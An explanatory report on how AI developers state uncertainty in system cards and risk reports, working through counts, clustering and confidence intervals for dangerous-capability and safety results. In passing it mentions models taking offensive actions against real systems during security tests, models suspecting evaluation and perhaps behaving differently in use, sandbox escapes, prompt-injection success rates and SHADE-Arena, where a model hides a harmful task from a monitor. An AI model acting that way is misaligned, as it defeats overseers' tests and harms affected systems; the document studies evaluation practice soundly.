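# How AI developers report uncertainty in system cards, dangerous-capability reports and research posts

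## The documents and the kinds of uncertainty in their numbers

Companies that train the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, test new models for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, and publish most of the results themselves. These results are mostly numbers, such as a score on a virology exam, the share of harmful requests that a model refused, or a count of escapes from a sealed test environment. Each number is an estimate, because different questions, a second run of the same questions or a stricter grader would have produced a somewhat different figure. Reporting uncertainty means telling readers how different it might have been. Machine-learning conferences push authors to do this with a checklist of questions on method and reporting. Companies that publish on their own sites don't have to complete one, so readers must work out what the developer has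 disclosed about each number and what it has left out. How much an omission matters depends on what the number is used to support, which varies with the kind of document.

### Three kinds of document

A system card is the document that a developer publishes with a model, describing its safety tests, capabilities and safeguards. The developer's own staff write it and run most of the tests in it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, and Anthropic says in it that it ran most of the evaluations in-house. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. Outsiders also do some of the testing. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) names three outside testers for the successor model, released in November 2026 as Fable 5.2 and Mythos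 5.2: the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design, and METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. Their work adds evidence to a card, but this differs from checking the developer's own figures.

A system card accompanies a decision about whether to release a model and with which safeguards. Its text can change after that decision. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised the alignment section six days later, adding, among other things, that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Anyone who quotes a number from a card should therefore note the date of the version.

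A capability-threshold report is a document, or part of a system card, in which a developer argues whether a model has reached a danger level defined in its safety framework, the company's published policy on severe risks. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, lists six companies that had a framework by April 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The levels are mostly defined in words. Anthropic's "CB-2" level is the ability to stand in for the scarce human experts a team would need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. No test has a passing score for that ability, so developers have to argue from test scores whether a model has reached the level.

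At OpenAI, the people who check the argument work inside the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process. A model at the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. OpenAI has said that it will publish its findings with each frontier release, but it can make a threshold judgment before then, and quickly. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was then unreleased. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and on expert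 assessments.

Anthropic now divides its evidence between two documents. A system card is released with each model and covers that model. A risk report comes out every three to six months and covers all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models and some internal ones, along with their safeguards and an overall judgment of the danger. Anthropic published the first risk report under its current policy in February 2026. Each card records whether and how the new model changes the assessment in the latest risk report, so the full argument behind a number in the card is often in the risk report. In the Fable 5.1 card, for example, Anthropic puts the risk of catastrophe from a misaligned model at "low", up from "very low", and refers the reader to the August 2026 risk report. It attributes the increase to a set of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations; no test score crossed a threshold.

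Under Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in-house specialists draft a risk report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then approve the report and share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps govern the company. Anthropic commits to a full outside review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits so much that a reader could not judge the conclusion. Since April 2026, the Trust can also ask for one.

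Some outside reviews go beyond that minimum. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the February risk report, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the danger from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it depends on developers for access and free use of their models, and Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could state its estimates in a later report. Such reviews are a much stronger check than no outside review, but a weaker one than an audit with full publication rights.

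The law has begun to affect this reporting. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate framework on how its safety practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and Anthropic has a similar one.

A research post is a safety study written by a laboratory's researchers. The laboratory publishes it on its own site or blog, without peer review and whenever it chooses. How much readers can check depends on what the laboratory releases with the post. Anthropic released a transcript with its post on incidents in which Claude models took offensive actions against real systems during security tests, so that others could build on its analysis. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) summarizes a longer paper, which contains the formulas. Research posts seldom include a release decision, but they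 can help a laboratory prepare for one. Anthropic published a pilot risk report on its alignment blog partly to try out the internal and external review that a binding argument would later need.

### A test of 100 questions

A few terms are enough to describe the numbers in these documents. Suppose a developer writes a test of 100 questions and asks a model each one five times. A question, task or scenario in a test is an item, so this test has 100 items. One attempt by the model at one item is a trial, so there are 500 trials. One pass through the whole test is a run, so there are five runs.

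In the first run the model answers 70 of the 100 questions correctly. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate like this 70% and the value that unlimited data of the same kind would give. For a proportion *p* from *n* independent trials,

standard error = √( *p* (1 − *p*) / *n* )

With *p* = 0.70 and *n* = 100 this is √(0.70 × 0.30 / 100) = √0.0021, or about 0.046: 4.6 percentage points.

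A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method that covers the true value in 95% of repeated studies. Anthropic's post on statistics gives the usual formula, which extends the interval 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score. Here that is 9 points, so the interval runs from 61% to 79%. The 95% applies to the method over many studies, since any single interval either contains the true value or does not.

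Suppose that over all five runs the model gives 350 correct answers in 500 trials, again 70%. The five answers to one question are not independent evidence, so putting *n* = 500 into the formula, which gives a standard error of 2.0 points, can understate the uncertainty. If the model always gets a given question right or always gets it wrong, the extra runs add nothing, and the standard error is still 4.6 points. If it has the same 70% chance on every question, 2.0 points is correct. Real tests fall somewhere between, and Anthropic recommends averaging the answers to each question first and then computing the standard error from the 100 averages.

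### What an error bar covers and what it leaves out

A score can mislead for five separate reasons: the choice of test items, the model's randomness, the grader, the elicitation, and the gap between the test and real harm. An error bar normally covers only the first two, without separating them.

The choice of items matters because the 100 questions stand in for all those that the developer might have asked. Anthropic calls this larger set the "question universe" and argues that an evaluator wants to know the average over it, rather than the average on the questions actually asked. This idea fits an exam with hundreds of unrelated questions better than it fits a handful of long tasks that experts have built by hand. One of the biology tests in the Fable 5.1 card consists of two tasks, on which Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. Anthropic treats a score of 0.80 as notable. The text gives no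 interval for either score. Repeating each task many times could produce a very narrow interval, but it would describe the model's performance on those two tasks, and readers could infer almost nothing from it about a third.

A model usually generates text with some randomness, so it can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. When a developer computes the standard error across items, each item's score already includes this randomness, so the error bar does too. When the developer instead repeats a fixed set of items and plots the spread between runs, the error bar shows only the model's randomness. Two error bars of equal length can therefore mean different things. Anthropic uses a bootstrap interval for a multiple-choice virology test in the card. A program resamples the data at random many times, recalculates the score each time and takes the middle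 95% of the results. The uncertainty this interval covers also depends on whether the program resampled questions, attempts or both.

More items and more trials narrow the error bar, but they don't correct for a grader (the person or program that marks the answers) that marks answers wrongly. Anthropic is unusually direct about this problem in one automated test on DNA synthesis screening. Mythos 5.1 met all five grading criteria for 1 of 10 targets, and even the lower of two levels of concern required 10 of 10. But the company warns that the automatic scoring may reject some valid approaches and pass some solutions that would not work, so the reader cannot tell whether 1 of 10 is too low or too high. Anthropic plans to drop the test from future cards.

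Elicitation is the set of prompts, tools, computing budget and training that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. Weak elicitation lowers scores and so makes a model look safer than it is. Refusals do the same. Anthropic therefore ran several of its biology tests on an earlier "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, with the safeguards removed, but even that version occasionally refused or underperformed. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some past evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, but it judged the risk of a large underestimate to be low. The Frontier Model Forum adds that users may find better techniques months after release, a problem that careful testing beforehand cannot remove.

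A change of set-up can change a test's results, as happened when Anthropic updated its virology test to support newer models' thinking and effort settings. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and 0.55 on the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Chance may account for part of this. Anthropic does not regard the shifts as meaningful for its threshold judgment, which seems right, since all four scores are more than double the human experts' average of 0.221. But the shifts matter to a reader who wants to know which model is better at virology, because they are about as large as the gap between the two models.

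The last source of uncertainty is the gap between the test and real harm. Benchmarks often connect only indirectly to real-world risks, as the Frontier Model Forum concedes, and developers seldom examine how well a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. On a test of automated influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. But Anthropic called the result inconclusive because models had come close to the test's ceiling and the campaign's targets were simulated people. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected an evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model did, and that Anthropic thinks this makes their behaviour outside the laboratory harder to predict. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, it could get a high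 score with a small error bar and still behave differently in use.

### Questions to put to a reported number

1. What did the developer count: questions, attempts, whole runs, or something else?
2. Which sources of uncertainty does the error bar cover, and is the difference between two models larger than chance would produce?
3. How far would the score move if the same model took the same test again?
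4. If the result is zero, how many attempts stand behind it, and how high could the true rate still be?
5. What score would have changed the decision? The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accepted Anthropic's judgment that the newer model stays below CB-2, but asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold.
6. Which of the questions on a conference checklist does the document leave unanswered?
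7. If the number comes from a research post, what data did the laboratory release, and has anyone outside it repeated the work?
8. Could a stranger recompute the result from what the developer printed?
9. Which claim does the number support once the reader has the answers, and how strongly?

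## Finding out what was counted: items, trials and repeated attempts

The denominator of a percentage is the number of things the developer counted. To work it out, a reader needs to know how many items the test had and how many times the model tried each one. A score out of 250 could come from 250 items tried once each or from one item tried 250 times.

### Recovering the count behind a percentage

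Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card reports its cyber tests well because it gives most of the numbers a reader needs. In one test, a model tries to turn known crashes in version 147 of the Firefox browser into working attacks (exploits). The model gets five trials at each of 50 categories of crash, for a total of 250. Mythos 5.1 produced full exploits in 245 trials (98.0%), Mythos 5 in 221 (88.4%) and Opus 5 in 131 (52.4%).

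Once the denominator is known, readers can convert other percentages into counts too. Mythos 5 gained at least partial control of the program in 90.0% of trials and Opus 5 in 87.2%, or 225 and 218 trials. Subtracting the full exploits leaves 4 trials in which Mythos 5 gained only partial control and 87 for Opus 5. Mythos 5 therefore completed the exploit much more often, although the two models gained at least partial control at similar rates.

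ExploitBench, another test in the card, uses 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Anthropic ran five trials per vulnerability under two conditions. In the "plain" condition the model made one uninterrupted attempt, and in the other the test software told it to keep trying if it stopped early. Anthropic's total of 410 trials (41 × 5 × 2) confirms that there were five trials per vulnerability in each condition. Mythos 5.1 reached a full exploit in 222 of the 410 trials, or 54%. The text doesn't split the 222 between the conditions, so the 54% averages two different procedures. Extra prompting gives the model more chances, so its success rate in the plain condition was probably somewhat lower than 54%.

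One test can also produce several scores with different denominators. ExploitBench breaks an exploit into 16 steps. One of its metrics, "Cap%", is the share of steps completed in three randomly chosen trials on each vulnerability. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra reports 100% on ExploitBench in a sentence that omits the metric and the number of trials. A reader who set that 100% beside Mythos 5.1's 54% might be comparing steps completed with full exploits.

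Sometimes a source gives the exact number of items but not the number of trials. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities. If it tried each one once, it found 1,638 or 1,639, the only counts that round to 89.6%. If it tried each one several times, the percentage could be an average over attempts or the share of vulnerabilities found at least once.

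Vague wording can also leave it unclear whether a result counts items or trials. Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test on open-source software had "roughly 830" starting points from 228 projects. The company reports that Mythos 5.1 got the top score on 17 "targets", and that Mythos 5 and Opus 5 got it in 13 and 4 "trials", respectively. The two words are interchangeable if each model tried each target once, but Anthropic doesn't state in the text that they did.

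### When the count is missing

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card has a table of misaligned outcomes, such as sending data to the wrong person or making a purchase without permission, in simulated workplace tasks. Astra's overall rate was 3.4%, against 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. In the text, OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks or attempts behind either rate. Elsewhere in the card it does give denominators, including 1,810 attacks in one test and more than 54,000 coding tasks in another.

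The percentages give a little information about the denominators. Astra's rate for unauthorized transactions was 6.8%, twice its overall rate. If every task had counted towards every category, the overall rate, which covers any bad outcome, would have been at least as high as the rate for each category. So the categories must have separate, smaller denominators. The smallest non-zero entry in the table is 0.2%. A single failure rounds to 0.2% only if there were about 400 trials or more, so that entry must be based on at least that many. They could be 400 different tasks or 40 tasks tried ten times each.

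A reader in this position can look for the design in an appendix, an earlier card or the paper that introduced the benchmark. If it isn't there, the honest way to quote the result is "3.4% of an unstated number of trials", without a margin of error, because a margin computed from a guessed denominator would imply a precision that nobody has established.

Relative changes are even harder to check. In another announcement, OpenAI says that Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol on an internal computer-use safety benchmark. That could be a fall from 80 failures to 9, or from 9 to 1. The figure also doesn't match the card's table, where the rates imply a reduction of 82% overall, or 62.5% when the models had instructions on when to ask for the user's approval. OpenAI ran the benchmark during training, so the announcement may describe an earlier version of Astra or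 a different set of tasks.

Repeated attempts can also change the meaning of a rate whose denominator is known. OpenAI reports that attacks using hidden malicious instructions had a success rate of 8.5% against Astra "across 15 attempts per scenario" in a test by Gray Swan, a security company. This is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the attackers' goals, not the share of all attempts that succeeded. If attempts are independent and every scenario is equally vulnerable, the rate per attempt is about 0.6%, because 1 − (1 − 0.006)¹⁵ is about 0.085. If instead attacks always succeed in 8.5% of scenarios and never succeed in the rest, the rate per attempt is 8.5%. The true rate is somewhere from 0.6% to 8.5%, and a security team would respond differently to those two extremes.

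Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, found a mismatch between prompts and responses in Anthropic's card for Claude 2, an early model. Anthropic reported that the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal in 4 cases out of 328 prompts. But it sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. The rate per response matters more for deployment because users receive responses. If a prompt counted whenever at least one of its five responses was harmful, there were between 4 and 20 harmful responses, a rate of 0.2% to 1.2%. Such gaps seem to be common. In a preliminary review of nine disclosures by frontier developers, Kaur found only one result that gave an exact numerator and denominator for a yes-or-no harm rate.

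### How much a repeated attempt is worth

Opus 5 produced 131 exploits in 250 Firefox trials, with five trials in each of 50 categories. It might have succeeded two or three times in every category, or on all five trials in 26 categories, once in another and never in the remaining 23. In the second case, as with the 100-question test, the repeats added almost no information. When trials of the same item tend to agree, statisticians call it clustering.

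A short calculation gives the amount of information lost to clustering. Suppose a test has *K* items and *m* trials per item, for a total of *n* = *Km* trials. Each trial scores 1 or 0, with variance σ² = *p*(1 − *p*). Let trials on different items be independent, and let ρ (rho), the intra-class correlation, be the correlation between two trials on the same item. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) equivalently defines ρ as the share of total variance that lies between clusters.

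The variance of a sum is the sum of the separate variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. An item with *m* trials has *m* variances of σ² and *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs, each with covariance ρσ². Its total number of successes therefore has variance

*m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ² = *m*σ² [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

Adding up the *K* items and dividing by *n*², because the score is the total divided by *n*, gives

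variance of the score = (σ² / *n*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

The part before the multiplication sign is the variance for *n* independent trials. The part in square brackets is the design effect, which the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys that interview people in groups. The design effect multiplies the standard error by its square root. Dividing *n* by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent trials that would be equally informative.

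For Opus 5, *p* = 0.524 and *n* = 250. If all the trials are independent, ρ is 0, the design effect is 1, and the standard error is 3.2 points, which gives a 95% margin of about ±6 points. If the five trials in a category always agree, ρ is 1 and the design effect is 5. The 250 trials then give only as much information as 50 independent trials, and the margin is about ±14 points. The card's text gives no interval for this result, so both margins come from the published counts and these assumptions about ρ. The five trials can't have agreed in every category, because the count behind *p*, 131, is not a multiple of five, but one mixed category would barely reduce the margin.

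The result for Mythos 5.1, 245 successes and five failures, is ambiguous in a similar way. The failures could all have come from one category that the model can't exploit, or one each from five categories that it usually can. Anthropic could resolve both ambiguities by publishing the 50 category scores.

Without those scores, a reader can only take a value of ρ from another source. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) describes a similarly structured test of fifteen tasks with five repetitions each. Intervals that treated the attempts as independent were about 1.5 times too narrow, which corresponds to a design effect of about 2.25 and a ρ of about 0.3. The same ρ would put the margin for Opus 5 near ±9 points. Data engineering is very different from browser exploits, so this is a plausible middle value rather than an estimate.

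More repeats can't make up for a shortage of items. The effective number of trials per item is *m* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ], which never exceeds 1/ρ, however many times (*m*) each item is run. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports this ceiling for models that graded the same answers ten times. It ranged from 1.04 to 3.13 across 42 combinations of model, prompt and data, so even unlimited repeats would have been equivalent to at most about three independent judgments per answer. In the Firefox test, with ρ at 0.5, doubling the trials to ten per category would raise the effective sample from 83 to 91. Using the same 250 extra trials to run five on each of 50 new categories would raise it to 167.

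Items can also form clusters. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), the longer paper behind Anthropic's post on statistics, calculates standard errors for Anthropic models on exams whose questions come in groups. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. It was nearly twice as large on MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in several languages, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test. Safety tests have the same structure when their writers generate many prompts from a few templates. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts per template, a correlation of just 0.1 within each template shrinks the effective sample to 29% of the nominal one. In a biology trial in the Fable 5.2 card, which thezvi quotes, 13 of 16 participants in one scenario said they could not have finished in 16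 hours without the model. The count is complete, but participants worked in teams, and teammates who share a session are likely to give similar answers.

The Firefox test has a more serious problem of this kind. When Anthropic first used it, for the Claude Mythos Preview card in April 2026, staff found that almost every successful run relied on the same two bugs, even when the model had started from different crash categories. This suggests that the 50 categories were partly different routes to the same two bugs. Anthropic therefore also ran a version without those bugs, and concluded that Mythos Preview could exploit four distinct bugs in all. The Firefox section of the Fable 5.1 card mentions neither the overlap nor the second version. If Opus 5 also depended on a few bugs, even ±14 points is too narrow a margin of error for its general skill with vulnerabilities.

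### Whether the items are the whole subject or a sample

Whether to use the design effect depends on what the score is supposed to describe. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites work by the economist Alberto Abadie and colleagues showing that correlation within groups is not enough to justify the correction, which depends on how the researchers chose the groups. The uncertainty estimate for the 50 Firefox categories has to allow for the possibility of having drawn different categories if these stand in for other vulnerabilities, but not if they are the whole subject.

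*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, benchmark accuracy measures performance on a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy estimates performance across a broader population of similar questions.

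The variance formula can be rearranged to separate the two:

variance of the score = ρσ² / *K* + (1 − ρ)σ² / *n*.

The term ρσ² / *K* comes from differences between items, and (1 − ρ)σ² / *n* comes from the model's inconsistency on the same item. For a claim about these items alone, only the second term applies. The table shows 95% margins, in percentage points, for Opus 5's 131 successes in 250, with and without the first term.

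| Correlation within a category (ρ) | Effective trials | Margin if the categories are a sample | Margin if the categories are fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | ±6.2 | ±6.2 |
| 0.25 | 125 | ±8.8 | ±5.4 |
| 0.5 | 83 | ±10.7 | ±4.4 |
| 0.75 | 63 | ±12.4 | ±3.1 |
| 1 | 50 | ±13.8 | 0 |

As the trials within a category agree more, the margin for repeating the same test shrinks, while the margin that treats the categories as a sample grows. If all five trials in each category agree, a repeat of the same test would give exactly the same score, but the five trials provide no more information about the category than one would. The choice of margin matters just as much for ExploitBench, where Mythos 5.1 scored 54%. Treating all 410 trials as independent gives a margin of about ±5 points, while treating the 41 vulnerabilities as a sample, with all ten trials on each in agreement, gives about ±15.

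There is a good case for treating the items as fixed. The Firefox crashes are the ones that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, happened to find in one version of the browser. They were not randomly sampled from all vulnerabilities, so an interval for "vulnerabilities in general" would assume sampling that never happened. A developer may also only want to know whether a new model does better than the last one on the same test, which doesn't require generalizing to other items.

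One reason to treat the test items as a sample is that developers use the scores to judge what a model could do to other software. Mozilla has already fixed the Firefox bugs, so the ability to exploit them is of little interest in itself. Anthropic cites Mythos 5.1's performance on its cyber tests as the reason for adding safeguards against offensive use, and those safeguards concern software that wasn't in the tests. Anthropic's idea of a "question universe" rests on the same reasoning. Non-random selection adds to the sampling error, so it is a poor reason to use the narrower interval. The wider margin is better for claims about other software, though even that is probably too small.

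A test can also treat some of its parts as fixed and others as a sample. At Meta, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) built a test of phone-using agents with 15 apps and 387 scenarios, described in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They treated the apps as fixed because they had chosen them deliberately, but treated the scenarios within each app as a sample. They then simulated many studies and checked how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true score. An interval that allowed only for variation between repeated attempts contained it 17% of the time. Allowing for changes in the app's data and appearance as well raised this to 56%, and also allowing for the choice of scenarios raised it to 95%.

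These corrections are less reliable when there are few items. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that clustered standard errors tend to be too small with fewer than about 50 clusters. The Firefox test just reaches that number, and ExploitBench has fewer. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* has only fifteen tasks, so although it resamples whole tasks to get the wider intervals, it presents them as descriptions of its own task set.

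### What complete counts make possible

The Mythos Preview card clearly states the items, trials and exclusions for its result on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking-competition challenges. Anthropic ran 35 of them, citing infrastructure constraints, with 10 trials per challenge for Mythos Preview and 30 for each of three comparison models. Mythos Preview succeeded in all 350 of its trials. Its score on all 40 challenges would therefore have been at least 87.5%, even if it had failed every trial of the missing five. Running 1,050 trials of each comparison model gives a more precise estimate of its performance on those 35 challenges, but doesn't cover any others.

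D'Oro and colleagues left out 105 of the 201 phone tasks in MobileWorld, an existing benchmark, and gave a reason for each exclusion. Forty needed outside services that they had no credentials for, 57 relied on server software that kept failing on the team's machines, and 8 shopping tasks were broken for every model. On the remaining 96, Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.7% of the time. No whole number of successes out of 96 rounds to 32.7%, so the figure probably averages several attempts at each task.

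Readers can also use the list of exclusions to work out the lowest and highest possible scores on the full benchmark. If Gemini had failed all 105 excluded tasks, it would have scored about 16% on all 201 tasks. If it had solved all the excluded tasks except the 8 broken ones, it would have scored about 64%. The range is wide because the team left out more than half of the benchmark, and extra attempts at the other 96 tasks would not narrow it much, no matter how many the team made.

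## Reading error bars and comparing two models

Anthropic sent its recent models harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and measured the harmless response rate, the share of replies that gave no help with the harm. Without a system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation), Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% (±0.73%) and Opus 5 scored 96.34% (±0.16%). Anthropic doesn't say beside the table whether "±" means one standard error or a 95% margin, which is about two standard errors. Fable 5.1 looks worse than Opus 5 in both cases, but the evidence is much stronger if "±" means a 95% margin.

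### Working out an undefined "±"

When two scores come from independent samples, the variance of the gap between them is the sum of their variances:

standard error of the gap = √( SE_A² + SE_B² )

The gap is 1.67 points. If 0.73 and 0.16 are standard errors, the reader can put them straight into the formula, but if they are 95% margins of error, the reader has to divide each by 1.96 first. The table shows the calculation both ways, using only the published figures and treating the two samples as independent.

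| | "±" is one standard error | "±" is a 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the gap | 0.75 points | 0.38 points |
| Gap in standard errors | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| 95% interval for the gap | 0.2 to 3.1 points | 0.9 to 2.4 points |
| Design effect that would make the gap non-significant | 1.3 | 5.0 |

The last row matters if the printed figures ignore clustering, which arises when, for example, the same prompts appear in several languages. On MGSM, the translated mathematics exam, the design effect was about 3.5. With a correction of that size, chance could easily explain the gap on the first reading, but not on the second.

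Another table in the same chapter of the card helps to decide between them. Mythos 5.1 scored 99.67% (±0.66%) on the 300 harmful prompts in Anthropic's election test, which is one failure. The standard error for that result is 0.33 points, half the printed ± value. Fable 5 refused two of the 300 harmless election prompts, or 0.67% (±0.93%), and the standard error is 0.47 points, again about half. The "±" in the election table is therefore a 95% margin. Both ± values match to the last digit if Anthropic used a multiplier of 1.968, which the t-distribution gives for 300 items, instead of 1.96. The harmful-request table probably follows the same convention, so 4.4 standard errors is the better reading.

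Anthropic's own statistical advice suggests the opposite. In 2024 Miller, who works there, proposed several ways to make evaluations more like experiments in other sciences. He recommended printing the standard error in parentheses beneath each score, along with the number of questions. He also advised researchers to cluster standard errors, average repeated answers, compare models question by question, and work out beforehand how many questions a comparison needs.

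Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, objects to using standard errors as error bars on charts. A bar of one standard error either way covers the true value only about 68% of the time, but viewers tend to treat bars that don't overlap as proof of a difference. He finds that most developers who plot error bars use standard errors, often without a label. The only plotted 95% intervals he came across were in a chart of task-completion times from METR, an outside evaluator. He recommends plotting and labelling 95% intervals and also reporting standard errors, so he and Miller disagree less than the title suggests. The unlabelled figures in the election table are already 95% margins, and a label of three or four words would keep readers from mistaking them for standard errors and doubling them.

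In the harmful-request table, the margin for Fable 5.1 is more than four times the margin for Opus 5. Solving the formula for the sample size gives about 3,600 independent answers for Fable 5.1 and about 53,000 for Opus 5, roughly a fifteenfold difference. Anthropic tested Opus 5 with and without extended thinking and Fable 5.1 only with it, but that would explain only about a twofold difference in sample size. Anthropic may have run a smaller sample for Fable 5.1 or calculated the margin differently, but it doesn't say which in the text.

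The system prompt is also a larger source of uncertainty in this comparison than sampling error. On claude.ai, where Anthropic's system prompt applies, the order reverses, with Fable 5.1 scoring 99.53% (±0.08%) and Opus 5 scoring 98.54% (±0.14%). These scores are more relevant to claude.ai users, while the earlier pair is more relevant to someone building a product without that system prompt.

### When the test is small

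The usual margin of error relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that many specialized tests have too few questions for this approximation to hold. They simulated 80,000 evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, in which they knew the model's true accuracy, and counted how often each kind of interval contained it. With 100 questions, the 95% interval based on the CLT contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so less often. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow.

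The shortfall of 2.5 points at 100 questions is an average, and the formula fails worst near 0% and 100%, where safety scores often fall. In the suicide and self-harm section of the card, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately in 94% (±7%) of long test conversations on claude.ai, a range of 87% to 101%. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) reproduces a conference checklist that warns authors against symmetric bars of this kind. The formula also gives a margin of zero whenever a model passes or fails every item, and Anthropic prints scores of 0% and 100% without a margin.

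The Wilson interval avoids both faults. It contains every true rate *p* for which the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error comes from *p* itself and not from the observed score:

| observed score − *p* | ≤ 1.96 √( *p* (1 − *p*) / *n* )

The scores and margins for the self-harm conversations are consistent with a sample of 50 for Fable 5.1, in which 47 conversations went well. The Wilson interval for that result runs from 84% to 98%. A Wilson interval cannot go above 100%, and the lower end of this one, which matters most to someone deciding whether the model is safe enough, is three points below the lower end of the printed margin.

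Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson intervals or Bayesian ones, which start from an assumed spread of possible accuracies and update it with the results. The Bayesian method had an advantage in their main simulations because it assumed the same spread of accuracies they had used to generate the data. When the two didn't match, it generally did no worse than the usual formula. Wilson intervals need no such assumption, but they need independent items. For clustered questions, only a Bayesian model that represented the clusters reached the right coverage at every sample size in the study. The researchers accept that the usual formula works for tests with thousands of questions, so their objection to it applies to the 50 conversations and hardly at all to the harmful-request table.

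### What goes into a labelled interval

A label such as "95% CI" specifies how often the method's intervals should contain the true value, but not what varies between imagined repetitions of the evaluation. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI labels the brackets in its table of fixed jailbreak attacks as 95% confidence intervals. Attacker models wrote the prompts, and OpenAI doesn't explain in the card whether the calculation treats each prompt as independent or allows for similar prompts from the same attacker.

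Anthropic is clearer about its bootstrap intervals for SHADE-Arena, a 24-task test in which a model must complete an ordinary job and a hidden harmful one without alerting a monitor. It says it resampled attempts and gave each task equal weight. The interval therefore reflects how consistently the model performs on those 24 tasks, but not the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Arawjo quotes a vaguer Anthropic caption for other results, "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", which could describe either standard errors or confidence intervals.

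The SHADE-Arena intervals omit another source of error. Anthropic tried several attacker prompts on every model and reported the highest-scoring run for each model and condition, which favours runs that scored high partly by luck. If a model's true success rate were 15% with each of five prompts, and each measured rate had a standard error of 3 points, the best of the five would average about 18.5%, and an interval drawn around it would be centred too high. Choosing the best prompt makes sense for finding out what a model can do at its most capable, but a fresh set of attempts with that prompt would give a fairer estimate of the model's success rate.

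Some lines on charts show the full range of results rather than a confidence interval. In its test of RNA sequence design, Anthropic draws lines from the lowest to the highest score in a model's eight attempts. This range can only widen with more attempts, whereas a confidence interval for the average would shrink.

### The interval around the capabilities index

Anthropic's capabilities index combines many benchmarks into one number per model. It is a version of an index made by the research group Epoch AI and uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each test's difficulty together. The scale sets Claude Sonnet 3.5 at 130. Mythos 5.1 scores 161.98, with a 95% interval from 158.20 to 169.00.

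Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and used the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Refits of this kind usually vary less than they should, because any two subsamples share at least 60% of all the benchmarks. The shortfall is easy to derive for a simple average.

Suppose the index were the average of *N* benchmark scores with variance *S*². If the benchmarks stand in for a much larger set, the average has variance *S*²/*N*. Now draw *m* of the *N* benchmarks without replacement. The average of the subsample varies around the full average with variance

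( *S*² / *m* ) × ( 1 − *m* / *N* ).

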